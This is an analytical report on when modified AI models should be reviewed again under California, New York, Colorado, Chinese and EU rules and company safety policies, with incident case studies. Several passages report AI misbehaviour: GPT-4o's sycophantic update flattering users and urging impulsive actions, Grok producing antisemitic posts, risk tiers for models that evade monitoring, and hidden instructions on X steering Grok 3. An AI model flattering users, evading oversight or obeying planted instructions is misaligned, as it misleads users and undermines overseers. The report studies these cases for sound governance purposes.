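A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds a reinforcement-learning stage of 3 × 10²⁵, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. The company would probably have to publish a report even if the added stage changed the model very little, because the updated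 version would be the model's first release as a frontier model.

A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or intends to train, a model using that much computing power. The law firm in change B probably wouldn't qualify, even if it fine-tuned a model far above the threshold, because someone else did the original training. SB 53 therefore seems not to cover most modifications by customers.

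The basic report is short and covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

However, these summaries cover only assessments the developer carried out under its own safety framework. SB 53 sets no minimum for what the developer must test again after a modification. If the framework didn't call for new tests, the developer could publish a report that relied on the old ones. A modification therefore triggers disclosure, but it leads to re-review only if the developer's framework requires it.

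SB 53 also doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". One company could count every version with new training, while another could count only versions that reach a higher level of risk. Both would satisfy the wording, but the second might release several noticeably better models without a new report.

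The developer must follow whatever definition it publishes and must not make materially false statements about whether it has. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen its definition, release a model the next day and publish its justification afterwards. Smaller frontier developers have even more freedom, because they don't have to publish how they identify the substantially modified models they must report on.

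Every year, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and the National Law Review expects the law's scope to change as a result. The review doesn't have to consider what counts as a substantial modification.

A release trigger also doesn't cover models that stay inside the company. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or testing. For internal use, SB 53 relies on elapsed time, requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

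### New York and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has almost the same release trigger as California's SB 53. The original version did not require a transparency report, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment added one modelled on California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the operative words, which are the same as in SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that large developers must also explain how they decide that a model is substantially modified. A company can probably use one definition of substantial modification in both states.

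New York may find it easier to tighten that definition because the Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt implementing rules. The office could specify, for example, that any new training for agent skills counts as a substantial modification.

Colorado once had a trigger much closer to the EU's. Its 2024 AI Act defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Businesses that used a high-risk system would have had to do a new impact assessment within 90 days of such a change. Like the EU's Act, it exempted some changes in systems that keep learning, if the business had planned for them in its initial assessment.

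Colorado repealed that law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. The new law will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

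Colorado's new law keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification", but such a modification now mainly triggers a notice. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a developer must tell the businesses that use its tool about such modifications, material updates, and changes that affect the tool's intended uses, limitations or risk controls. Anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a tool in a way that brings it under the law also becomes its developer, much as under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act.

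In Schnurr's hospital example, where a recalibrated risk score may have disrupted a second system's alarms, the hospital would at least learn from this notice that the score had changed. Developers must also supply the tool's known limitations and instructions for monitoring it, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. But the recipients of the notice would decide whether to test the tool again.

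The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. It therefore creates no legal duty to review a modified model again.

### China's repeat assessment

In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires providers to set up a mechanism for "organizing in-house safety assessments again after important model updates and upgrades". The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration and testing of AI services that could influence public opinion.

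The standard doesn't define "important", so the provider decides which updates qualify, as in California. The provider also does the assessment in-house, and the wording places it after the update, so it's unclear whether it must be finished before users get the new version. An inspector would check whether the provider has a safety assessment on record for each important update, but could miss updates that the provider classed as unimportant, since the inspector may have no list of them.

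Unlike SB 53, the standard details what a safety assessment can involve. In its reference method, the tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and infringement of privacy. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The provider must update the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model on the exact test.

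As with the triage system's acceptance limit, a model can pass even if it has become much worse. A model whose share of acceptable answers fell from 99% to 91% would pass, although it would give nine times as many unacceptable answers. The listed risks also mostly concern what a model writes, so the test might reveal little about a model that had learned to run code or break into computers.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

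### Why companies used multiples of effective compute

AI companies' early safety policies had numerical triggers, usually based on effective compute. This measure combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times the old one's.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute that triggered testing | Time that triggered testing |
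|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

If computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, an example that Anthropic uses in its current policy. At that rate, effective compute would reach a twofold trigger in just under four months, a fourfold trigger in about seven and a half, and a sixfold trigger in nearly ten. Anthropic's time limit would therefore usually have come before its compute limit.

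Under the original system, Anthropic wanted its tests to leave enough buffer that a model that passed would probably still be below the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Testing again after a fourfold increase would therefore leave a margin of 1.5 times. The company could schedule the next test by tracking effective compute, without testing for the dangerous ability each time.

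In practice, Anthropic couldn't establish the buffer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy history that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to do so, and that its techniques couldn't confidently make such predictions. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Without a reliable buffer, there is no particular reason to test at four times rather than three or eight.

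The three-month limit caused a different problem. Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answered. The company concluded that the short interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and extended it to six months. The argument is reasonable, since a hurried test may miss an ability, but the longer interval also doubled the time for which a missed ability could go unnoticed.

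Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the officer responsible for the policy decided otherwise.

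Comparing each model with the last one fully assessed was a good choice because it kept small gains from accumulating unnoticed. The policy also sensibly let the officer set a limit lower than a fourfold increase when a model was just below a dangerous level, since even a small gain could then take it to that level.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, but it used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no metric for the improvements fine-tuning produced. A reinforcement-learning stage that greatly improved a model in two weeks might therefore not have triggered a full assessment for months.

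OpenAI identified the same trend when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training, so it could release better models more often. It wanted tests that could keep up.

### What the current policies require

Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the rewrite mainly as a response to competition, since a company that paused alone might let less careful developers set the pace. That concern explains why Anthropic weakened some of its promises about safeguards, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring how much a model has changed.

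In version 3.4, which dates from July 2026, Anthropic relies on a mixture of time and capability. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public and some that it uses internally. It also promises a separate analysis in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
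- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly". The model used for comparison also changes whenever Anthropic publishes an analysis, including one in a system card. This is fine if each analysis is thorough, but if one is brief, then to trigger a new analysis, the next model has to be significantly more capable than a model Anthropic examined only lightly.

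A separate analysis is required for internal models when risk is greater, but for public models when capability is greater. Suppose a new version is no more capable than the last but much more likely to deceive people. It might need a separate analysis if Anthropic used it internally, but this rule wouldn't require one for a public release, and the version could wait for the next Risk Report.

A Risk Report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so a version released just after the first report's cut-off could go about seven months without being covered. In the meantime, the public would depend on its system card, if it had one.

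OpenAI's policy covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a risk threshold that existing safeguards don't address. One such threshold is the ability to automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets. The policy can also cover an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, each covered model goes through quick tests before deployment that indicate whether it may have reached a new risk tier. To decide whether it has, OpenAI also considers slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and evaluations by outside organisations.

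Google DeepMind also relies on judgement. Its September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another for a later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

All three companies have therefore replaced numerical thresholds with terms such as "significantly" and "materially". These terms can cover a training stage that uses too little compute to exceed a compute multiple. But an outsider could in principle have calculated whether a model had passed a fourfold limit, while the company largely decides what counts as "significantly more capable".

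### How companies have handled point releases

A point release is an update that changes only the number after the decimal point in a model's version, such as from 4.5 to 4.6. Anthropic has given several of these releases a full assessment, even though the numbering can make them look like small changes.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It did so because it was getting harder to rule out that a model could automate a junior researcher's work, and because the assessments had become more subjective than the company wanted. In February 2026 it published such a report for Opus 4.6, alongside a system card. It later published a long system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

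OpenAI has sometimes used shorter documents, such as the November 2025 addendum to GPT-5's system card that described GPT-5.1. An addendum is reasonable if the developer has checked that the earlier findings still apply, but the reader has to consult two documents and work out which results are still current.

Developers may publish no document at all for some updates. OpenAI warns that later versions of GPT-6 Astra may score differently, which suggests that it expects to change the model without publishing a full new set of results each time. SB 53 allows this as long as the changes don't meet OpenAI's own definition of a substantial modification.

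Version numbers are therefore a poor trigger, especially since companies choose them. Anthropic has proposed a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified". This avoids relying on version numbers, but someone must still decide what counts as "substantially modified".

### Agent training under each kind of trigger

Change C, a reinforcement-learning stage that teaches a model agent skills, shows where the three kinds of trigger differ.

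Under a release trigger, whether a model must be reviewed again depends on who gets it. If a large developer offers the model to customers, there is a strong case that it counts as substantially modified under SB 53, because it can now do things that the previous report didn't cover. The developer would then have to publish a new report by the day of release. If it used the model only to write its own software, it would not have to publish one, even though an agent with access to the company's systems might be more dangerous than one that customers use under restrictions.

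China's standard would probably treat the stage as an important update, but the provider could pass the repeat assessment by showing that the model still wrote acceptable answers. Colorado's law would apply only if the model were part of a tool for important decisions about consumers, such as who gets a loan. The developer would then have to notify the businesses that used it.

A capability trigger could apply to both internal and public use. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model in the first tier for loss of control can reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks, but not nearly as well as human experts. A model in the second tier roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. Agent training could plausibly move a model towards the second tier, but a training stage that made it much better at long tasks without teaching it to evade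 monitoring might leave it in the first tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

A time trigger would eventually lead to a review of the changed model, even if no one had noticed what it could do. If changes are equally likely at any point in a six-month cycle, the average wait for a review is three months. That may be acceptable for slow changes in style or accuracy, but it is too long for an agent that might misuse its access on the first day.

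A time trigger can also require reviews too often. If a developer hasn't changed a model, its circumstances or its safeguards, a complete set of new tests will mostly repeat old results unless testing methods have improved. A better test can find an ability that earlier tests missed.

### Testing to find out whether to test

Capability triggers seem circular because a developer has to assess a model if it has become significantly more capable, but usually can't tell whether it has without assessing it. A careless developer could also avoid the trigger by not checking for capability gains.

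The usual reply is that a quick screening test can come before a full review. Anthropic's preliminary assessment worked this way, and OpenAI's quick tests do now. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, describes OpenAI's plan as combining quick "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives".

For example, suppose a developer makes 50 updates a year, and five of them significantly increase a dangerous ability. A full assessment costs $500,000 and a screening test costs $10,000. Fully assessing every update would cost $25 million a year. The developer could instead screen every update and fully assess only those the test flags. If the test catches 90% of the significant updates and wrongly flags 20% of the others, the developer would carry out an average of 13.5 full assessments a year. The total cost, including screening, would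 be about $7.3 million a year, and the developer would miss an average of one significant update every two years.

If the screen catches only 60% of the significant updates, the developer spends about $6.5 million and misses two a year. The number of flagged updates falls only from 13.5 to 12, so the developer might not notice that its screen has become four times as likely to miss a significant update.

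The developer can look for this problem by fully assessing some of the updates that passed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar check on whether the quick tests measure the right things. But random checks may take a long time to find the problem. In the second example, 38 updates pass the screen each year and two of them are significant. If the developer picks five of the 38 at random, it has only about a 25% chance of including at least one of the significant ones. Choosing updates whose training gave the developer some reason to expect new abilities would work better.

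The screen also has to test a skill that the dangerous task requires. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. For example, a model that can't find simple security flaws probably can't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, but one that can find them may still fail at other steps of the attack.

However, the same framework treats a single attempt to measure a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. As with the Code of Practice's lighter tests, a low score is reassuring only if the testers made a real effort, which adds to the work of screening. Anthropic has admitted that some of its full evaluations lacked basic techniques, which suggests that weak testing is a problem in practice.

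For change C, a better answer to the objection would be a rule requiring a full assessment after any training intended to add a new kind of ability. The developer designed the stage to teach agent skills, so it knows without a test that the model may have gained some. Under this rule, screening would be for changes with no such purpose, such as retraining on newer data, where a large gain would be a surprise.

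Anthropic's present rule for public models applies when the company determines that a model is significantly more capable, so it seems to require no separate analysis when the company is unsure. The rule could instead require an assessment unless the developer can show that the model is not significantly more capable. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used this kind of presumption when deciding on safeguards. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had, and Anthropic's 2025 policy required the same.

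With the burden reversed, a developer could no longer avoid the trigger by not testing. But the rule would require more work as models approached dangerous levels, because quick tests could rule out danger in fewer cases. Anthropic had already reached this point with automated research when it promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Near a threshold, a developer may have to assess nearly every significant update in full.

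## Changes that leave the weights alone

Companies often change what a model does without training it. They rewrite its instructions, connect it to something new or alter the software that runs it. None of these changes, however large their effect, would set off a review trigger based on training compute.

### How behaviour changes without training

When a chatbot answers, its software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and any search results or documents into one text. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. Separate code picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A filter may then block the answer. Training changes only the weights, so a company can change every other part of this process without retraining the model.

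Settings can also change how a model responds. Willison notes that xAI's Grok 4 Fast used the same weights with and without step-by-step reasoning, and developers switched between the two with a parameter.

The data connected to a system can supply much of its power. Sun and colleagues describe Clearview AI, whose face-recognition system compares photographs with a database of more than 50 billion images. A US settlement restricted access to the database but left the company free to sell the algorithm. A buyer would need another database of faces to identify strangers, but could connect one without retraining the model.

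### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. According to the company's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

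Users noticed because the replies were out of place. xAI did not reveal who had made the change, how the company found it or when it ended, but admitted that the person had bypassed its existing review of prompt changes. It began publishing Grok's prompts, promised further checks to stop employees changing them without review, and announced a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems missed. An xAI co-founder had also blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

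The July incident was worse. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the bot, and the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. By experimenting with the instructions, its engineers identified three lines as responsible. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. In threads that already contained hate speech, Grok reinforced it. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

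Two of those three lines would look ordinary in any social-media bot's prompt, so someone reviewing the prompt might well have approved them. Outsiders could not have read them beforehand either. Willison points out that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the prompts xAI published after the May incident.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is true of the change but probably not of its effect. Willison quotes the software developer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small prompt change couldn't push other models into racism and Nazism. Bicking may be overstating this, since the developers of AlienChat got another company's model to produce sexual content at scale partly by altering its system prompts. But models clearly differ in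 how far instructions can push them. A review of the weights should therefore include hostile or careless system prompts, because someone may later write one.

Later in July, xAI reported a related problem with its newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a viral meme about the earlier incident and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". The material the model could search had changed, so a review trigger that depends on the provider making a change would not have applied. xAI fixed the problem with another prompt change. Outsiders can also deliberately exploit a model's access to online material. In February, a user had shown that hidden instructions posted on X could make Grok 3 answer a made-up keyword with a haiku.

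### Faults in the software that served Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software that runs its models for customers. In August and September 2025, these faults made Claude's answers worse, although the company never meant to change the model's behaviour.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September |
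| Corrupted output | Misconfigured servers sometimes favoured wildly unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Token selection | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 |

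The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server.

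The token-selection fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared because parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and identified different tokens as the most likely. They added a workaround. In August they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, and exposed a second bug that it had been hiding.

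Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

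Anthropic then developed tests that were better at telling working software from broken, and promised to run tests continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty method of selecting tokens with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

### Layers of change, and a chain of hospital systems

Both Grok incidents began in the system layer of Schnurr's four layers (model, system, safeguards and organisation), and most of xAI's promises in May concerned the organisational layer. The Claude faults are harder to place because Schnurr's examples are mostly deliberate changes to an AI system, and an engineer who spreads requests more evenly across servers doesn't think of that as modifying Claude. Regulators who adopt these layers should explicitly include serving software in the system layer.

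A system can also start to behave differently because of a change to another system, as the ward alarms might in Schnurr's hospital example. The full chain has four systems, each from a different vendor and each assessed separately:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications from an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
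- System C watches patients on the ward afterwards. It raises the alarm sooner for those A rated as high-risk and later for the rest, so that staff don't get too many alarms.
- System D helps to allocate intensive-care beds, partly on the basis of C's estimate that a patient will deteriorate.

Suppose C treats anyone with a risk above 10% as high-risk. The planned update to A might lower an 82-year-old's score from 12% to 8%. The new estimate is better, but it makes B less cautious with this patient, and C needs worse readings before it raises the alarm. The vendors of B and C validated their systems with the old scores, which put patients like this one in the high-risk group. If C now misses a deterioration, D may give the bed to someone else.

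No one in this chain has clearly triggered a new review. A's update was a planned change, and nobody modified the other three systems. Schnurr doesn't settle who should be responsible, but C's vendor could help by stating which scores it used for validation. If 30% of patients in its validation data scored above 10%, and the share in the hospital fell to 20% in the month after A's update, the hospital would have a reason to have C tested again. It could make this comparison without knowing how A works.

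### Choosing prompts to stay below a legal line

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might respond to the AI Act with "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Such conduct saves money and complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one example, a company uses a high-risk system and wants to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning the model could count as a substantial modification, which would make the company the system's provider. The company might instead write new prompts and argue that it has hardly changed the system, even if the effect is the same.

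The saving could be considerable, since Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act may cost up to €400,000 for some systems. As a precedent, they note that when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

Even one new paragraph in a recruitment system's prompt can be a substantial modification, which weakens the legal argument that a change needs no new review if it leaves the weights alone. In practice, a company might still avoid review, because a prompt change may leave only a log entry as evidence, while fine-tuning leaves a dataset, a bill and a new set of weights.

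Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoision of the Act. It would also be hard to prove, because prompts are cheaper and quicker than fine-tuning and most companies would try them first anyway. The one-third compute threshold gives companies almost no reason to prefer prompts, since nearly every fine-tune is far below it. But if regulators required a safety test after every fine-tune and not after prompt changes, they would create the incentive that Yew and colleagues describe.

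### A new model or a modified system?

Under a framework by Pacchiardi and colleagues, described by Sun and colleagues, a modified general-purpose model would count as new based on how its behaviour had changed. If the framework covered prompt changes, the Grok of 8 July might have counted as a new model for 16 hours. The argument for this view is that Grok's posts affected readers in the same way whether the cause was in the prompt or the weights.

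Counting a system prompt as part of the model would have strange consequences. One set of weights may serve thousands of businesses, each with its own prompt, and each combination could be a separate model. A provider's duties, such as summarising training data, would also make little sense for a prompt, which has no training data. Sun and colleagues' definition also excludes prompts from the model.

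A real case of change D, the extra paragraph in a system prompt, occurred on 16 April 2026, when Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. The instruction made the tool worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later, as its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains. Customers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected, and the weights had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms. It is much simpler to conclude that Anthropic modified one system and left the models alone than that it released new versions of three models that day and withdrew them all within the week.

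Treating a prompt change as a modification of the system also puts responsibility on whoever wrote the prompt. The court in the AlienChat case held the developers responsible on this basis, although they argued that the model itself could already write sexual content.

This answer is weak because modifying an ordinary chatbot usually has no legal consequence. Under the AI Act, Grok's new instructions would have produced a modified system that nobody had to assess. The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap for models with systemic risk, because a provider may have to update its Model Report even if the result isn't considered a new model. But the Act's duties for these models took effect only after both Grok incidents, and they don't apply to a business that only writes prompts for someone else's model.

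### Adding agent tools to a chatbot

Suppose an office chatbot can only write text, and its provider adds planning features and access to email, calendars and staff records. The weights stay the same, unlike in change C, where the provider trains the model to use such tools. A bad answer used to do harm only if a person acted on it, but now the system can email a rejection to a job applicant before any employee has read it.

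Schnurr fears that such a system could drift into hiring decisions. Article 25's rule on changes of purpose fits that case poorly. The provider has added only general features and the customer has asked only for an office assistant, so neither has chosen a high-risk purpose.

A model that has been given tools, like one given a new prompt, is better described as a modified system than as a new model, provided that the modification carries a duty to test. The case for calling it a new model is stronger than it was for a prompt, because the old tests may not have covered anything the system can now do. But the risk depends largely on permissions, and the model's provider may not know which ones each customer has granted. A chatbot that can read a calendar poses a quite different risk from one that can delete records. The provider could test how the model uses tools in general, and the customer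 could test it with the permissions it intends to grant. A workable trigger for testing would be the first time a system gains the power to alter records, spend money or contact people outside the company. The Commission reasons similarly in its cybersecurity guidance about the dashboard that gained control of industrial machines.

### The kind of change or its measured effect

The trigger for a new review could depend on the kind of change or on its effects. Hacker and Holweg favour judging by the kind of change. According to Sun and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg classify system prompts, connected databases and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and larger fine-tunes, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour judging by effects. The cases in this table suggest that each approach misses a lot.

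| Change | Rule based on kind | Rule based on measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's July instructions | Exempt, if prompts are insubstantial | Review, if the test includes threads with extremist posts |
| Claude's routing fault | Exempt, because nobody would think to list it | Review, if the test runs on the live service and is large enough |
| Claude Code's word limits | Exempt | Depends on which tests Anthropic runs |
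| Recalibration of hospital System A | Exempt, as a planned update | Exempt if the test covers A alone, since A improved |
| Agent tools for a chatbot | Review, if the list includes tools | Review, if the test lets the model use them |

A company can apply a rule based on the kind of change before making the change, and an inspector can check it afterwards without running tests. But knowing the kind of change tells a reviewer little about its risk. Hacker and Holweg's list, for example, would exempt the changes behind both Grok incidents.

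A rule based on effect works only if the tests can detect the effect. Anthropic had tried out its word limits for several weeks and found no decline. It ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one of these tests showed a drop of 3%. The rule would also have to specify which effects count. A 3% drop on a programming test matters to customers, but it is no reason to repeat an assessment of biological weapons.

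Detecting small or intermittent effects requires very large tests. Suppose Claude's routing fault turned half of the misrouted answers from right to wrong. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a model that normally scored 80% would lose 0.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would need nearly 160,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it began. In the worst hour, when the loss would have been 8 points, about 450 of each would have been enough. Either test would work only if its questions passed through the same routing software as customers' requests.

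The two approaches work better together. Certain kinds of change should trigger tests, and the results should determine whether a fuller review is needed. Anthropic now does something similar for Claude Code. It runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and any change that might make the model less capable also gets a trial period and a gradual release. The tests take little work because no training has to be repeated, and a company that finds a problem can restore the old prompt within minutes.

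The arrangement depends on the company knowing it has made a relevant change. In May 2025 an xAI employee bypassed the review, and in August Anthropic's engineers didn't realise that balancing the load on their servers could affect the quality of answers. To catch changes like these, a company has to keep testing the live service even when it believes nothing has changed.

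## Silent updates to deployed models

A company that runs a model can test it continuously and look up what its engineers changed. Customers and regulators usually see only the model's name and its answers, and the name can stay the same when the model changes.

### How a model changes under the same name

A business that builds on a model usually reaches it through an API and puts the model's name in each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Others, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refer to a dated snapshot that should stay fixed. Developers can choose a snapshot, which they call "version pinning", but people who use a chatbot app generally can't. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it released five major updates to the model under the same name.

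Pinning at best fixes the weights, and serving faults like those that affected Claude in 2025 can still change the answers. A hosting company can also redirect an old name to a different model. In January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, but customers who didn't read it could have noticed the change only from the answers.

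Two versions can also share a name for a while. In a gradual rollout, the provider moves users to the new version over hours or days. During an A/B test, both versions stay in use. Either way, two people may be using different versions at the same moment.

Companies that host openly released models have a financial reason to substitute cheaper ones. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-405B needs 810 gigabytes, too much for ten 80-gigabyte chips. At 8 bits it fits on six chips, and the smaller Llama-3.1-70B fits on two at 16 bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes both substitutions as ways for a host to cut costs while charging for the original. Even if the host means no harm, its customers would be relying on test results for a model they aren't using.

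### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

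The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

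| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | The update went ahead to user trials | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some found the behaviour slightly "off" | They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
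| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | The measurements weren't detailed enough to show sycophancy |

OpenAI acted on the good numbers despite the testers' unease. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because such tests count signals like thumbs-up ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them. Users would probably have rated the model well whether or not its answers were good for them.

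By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results are good. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce all updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations.

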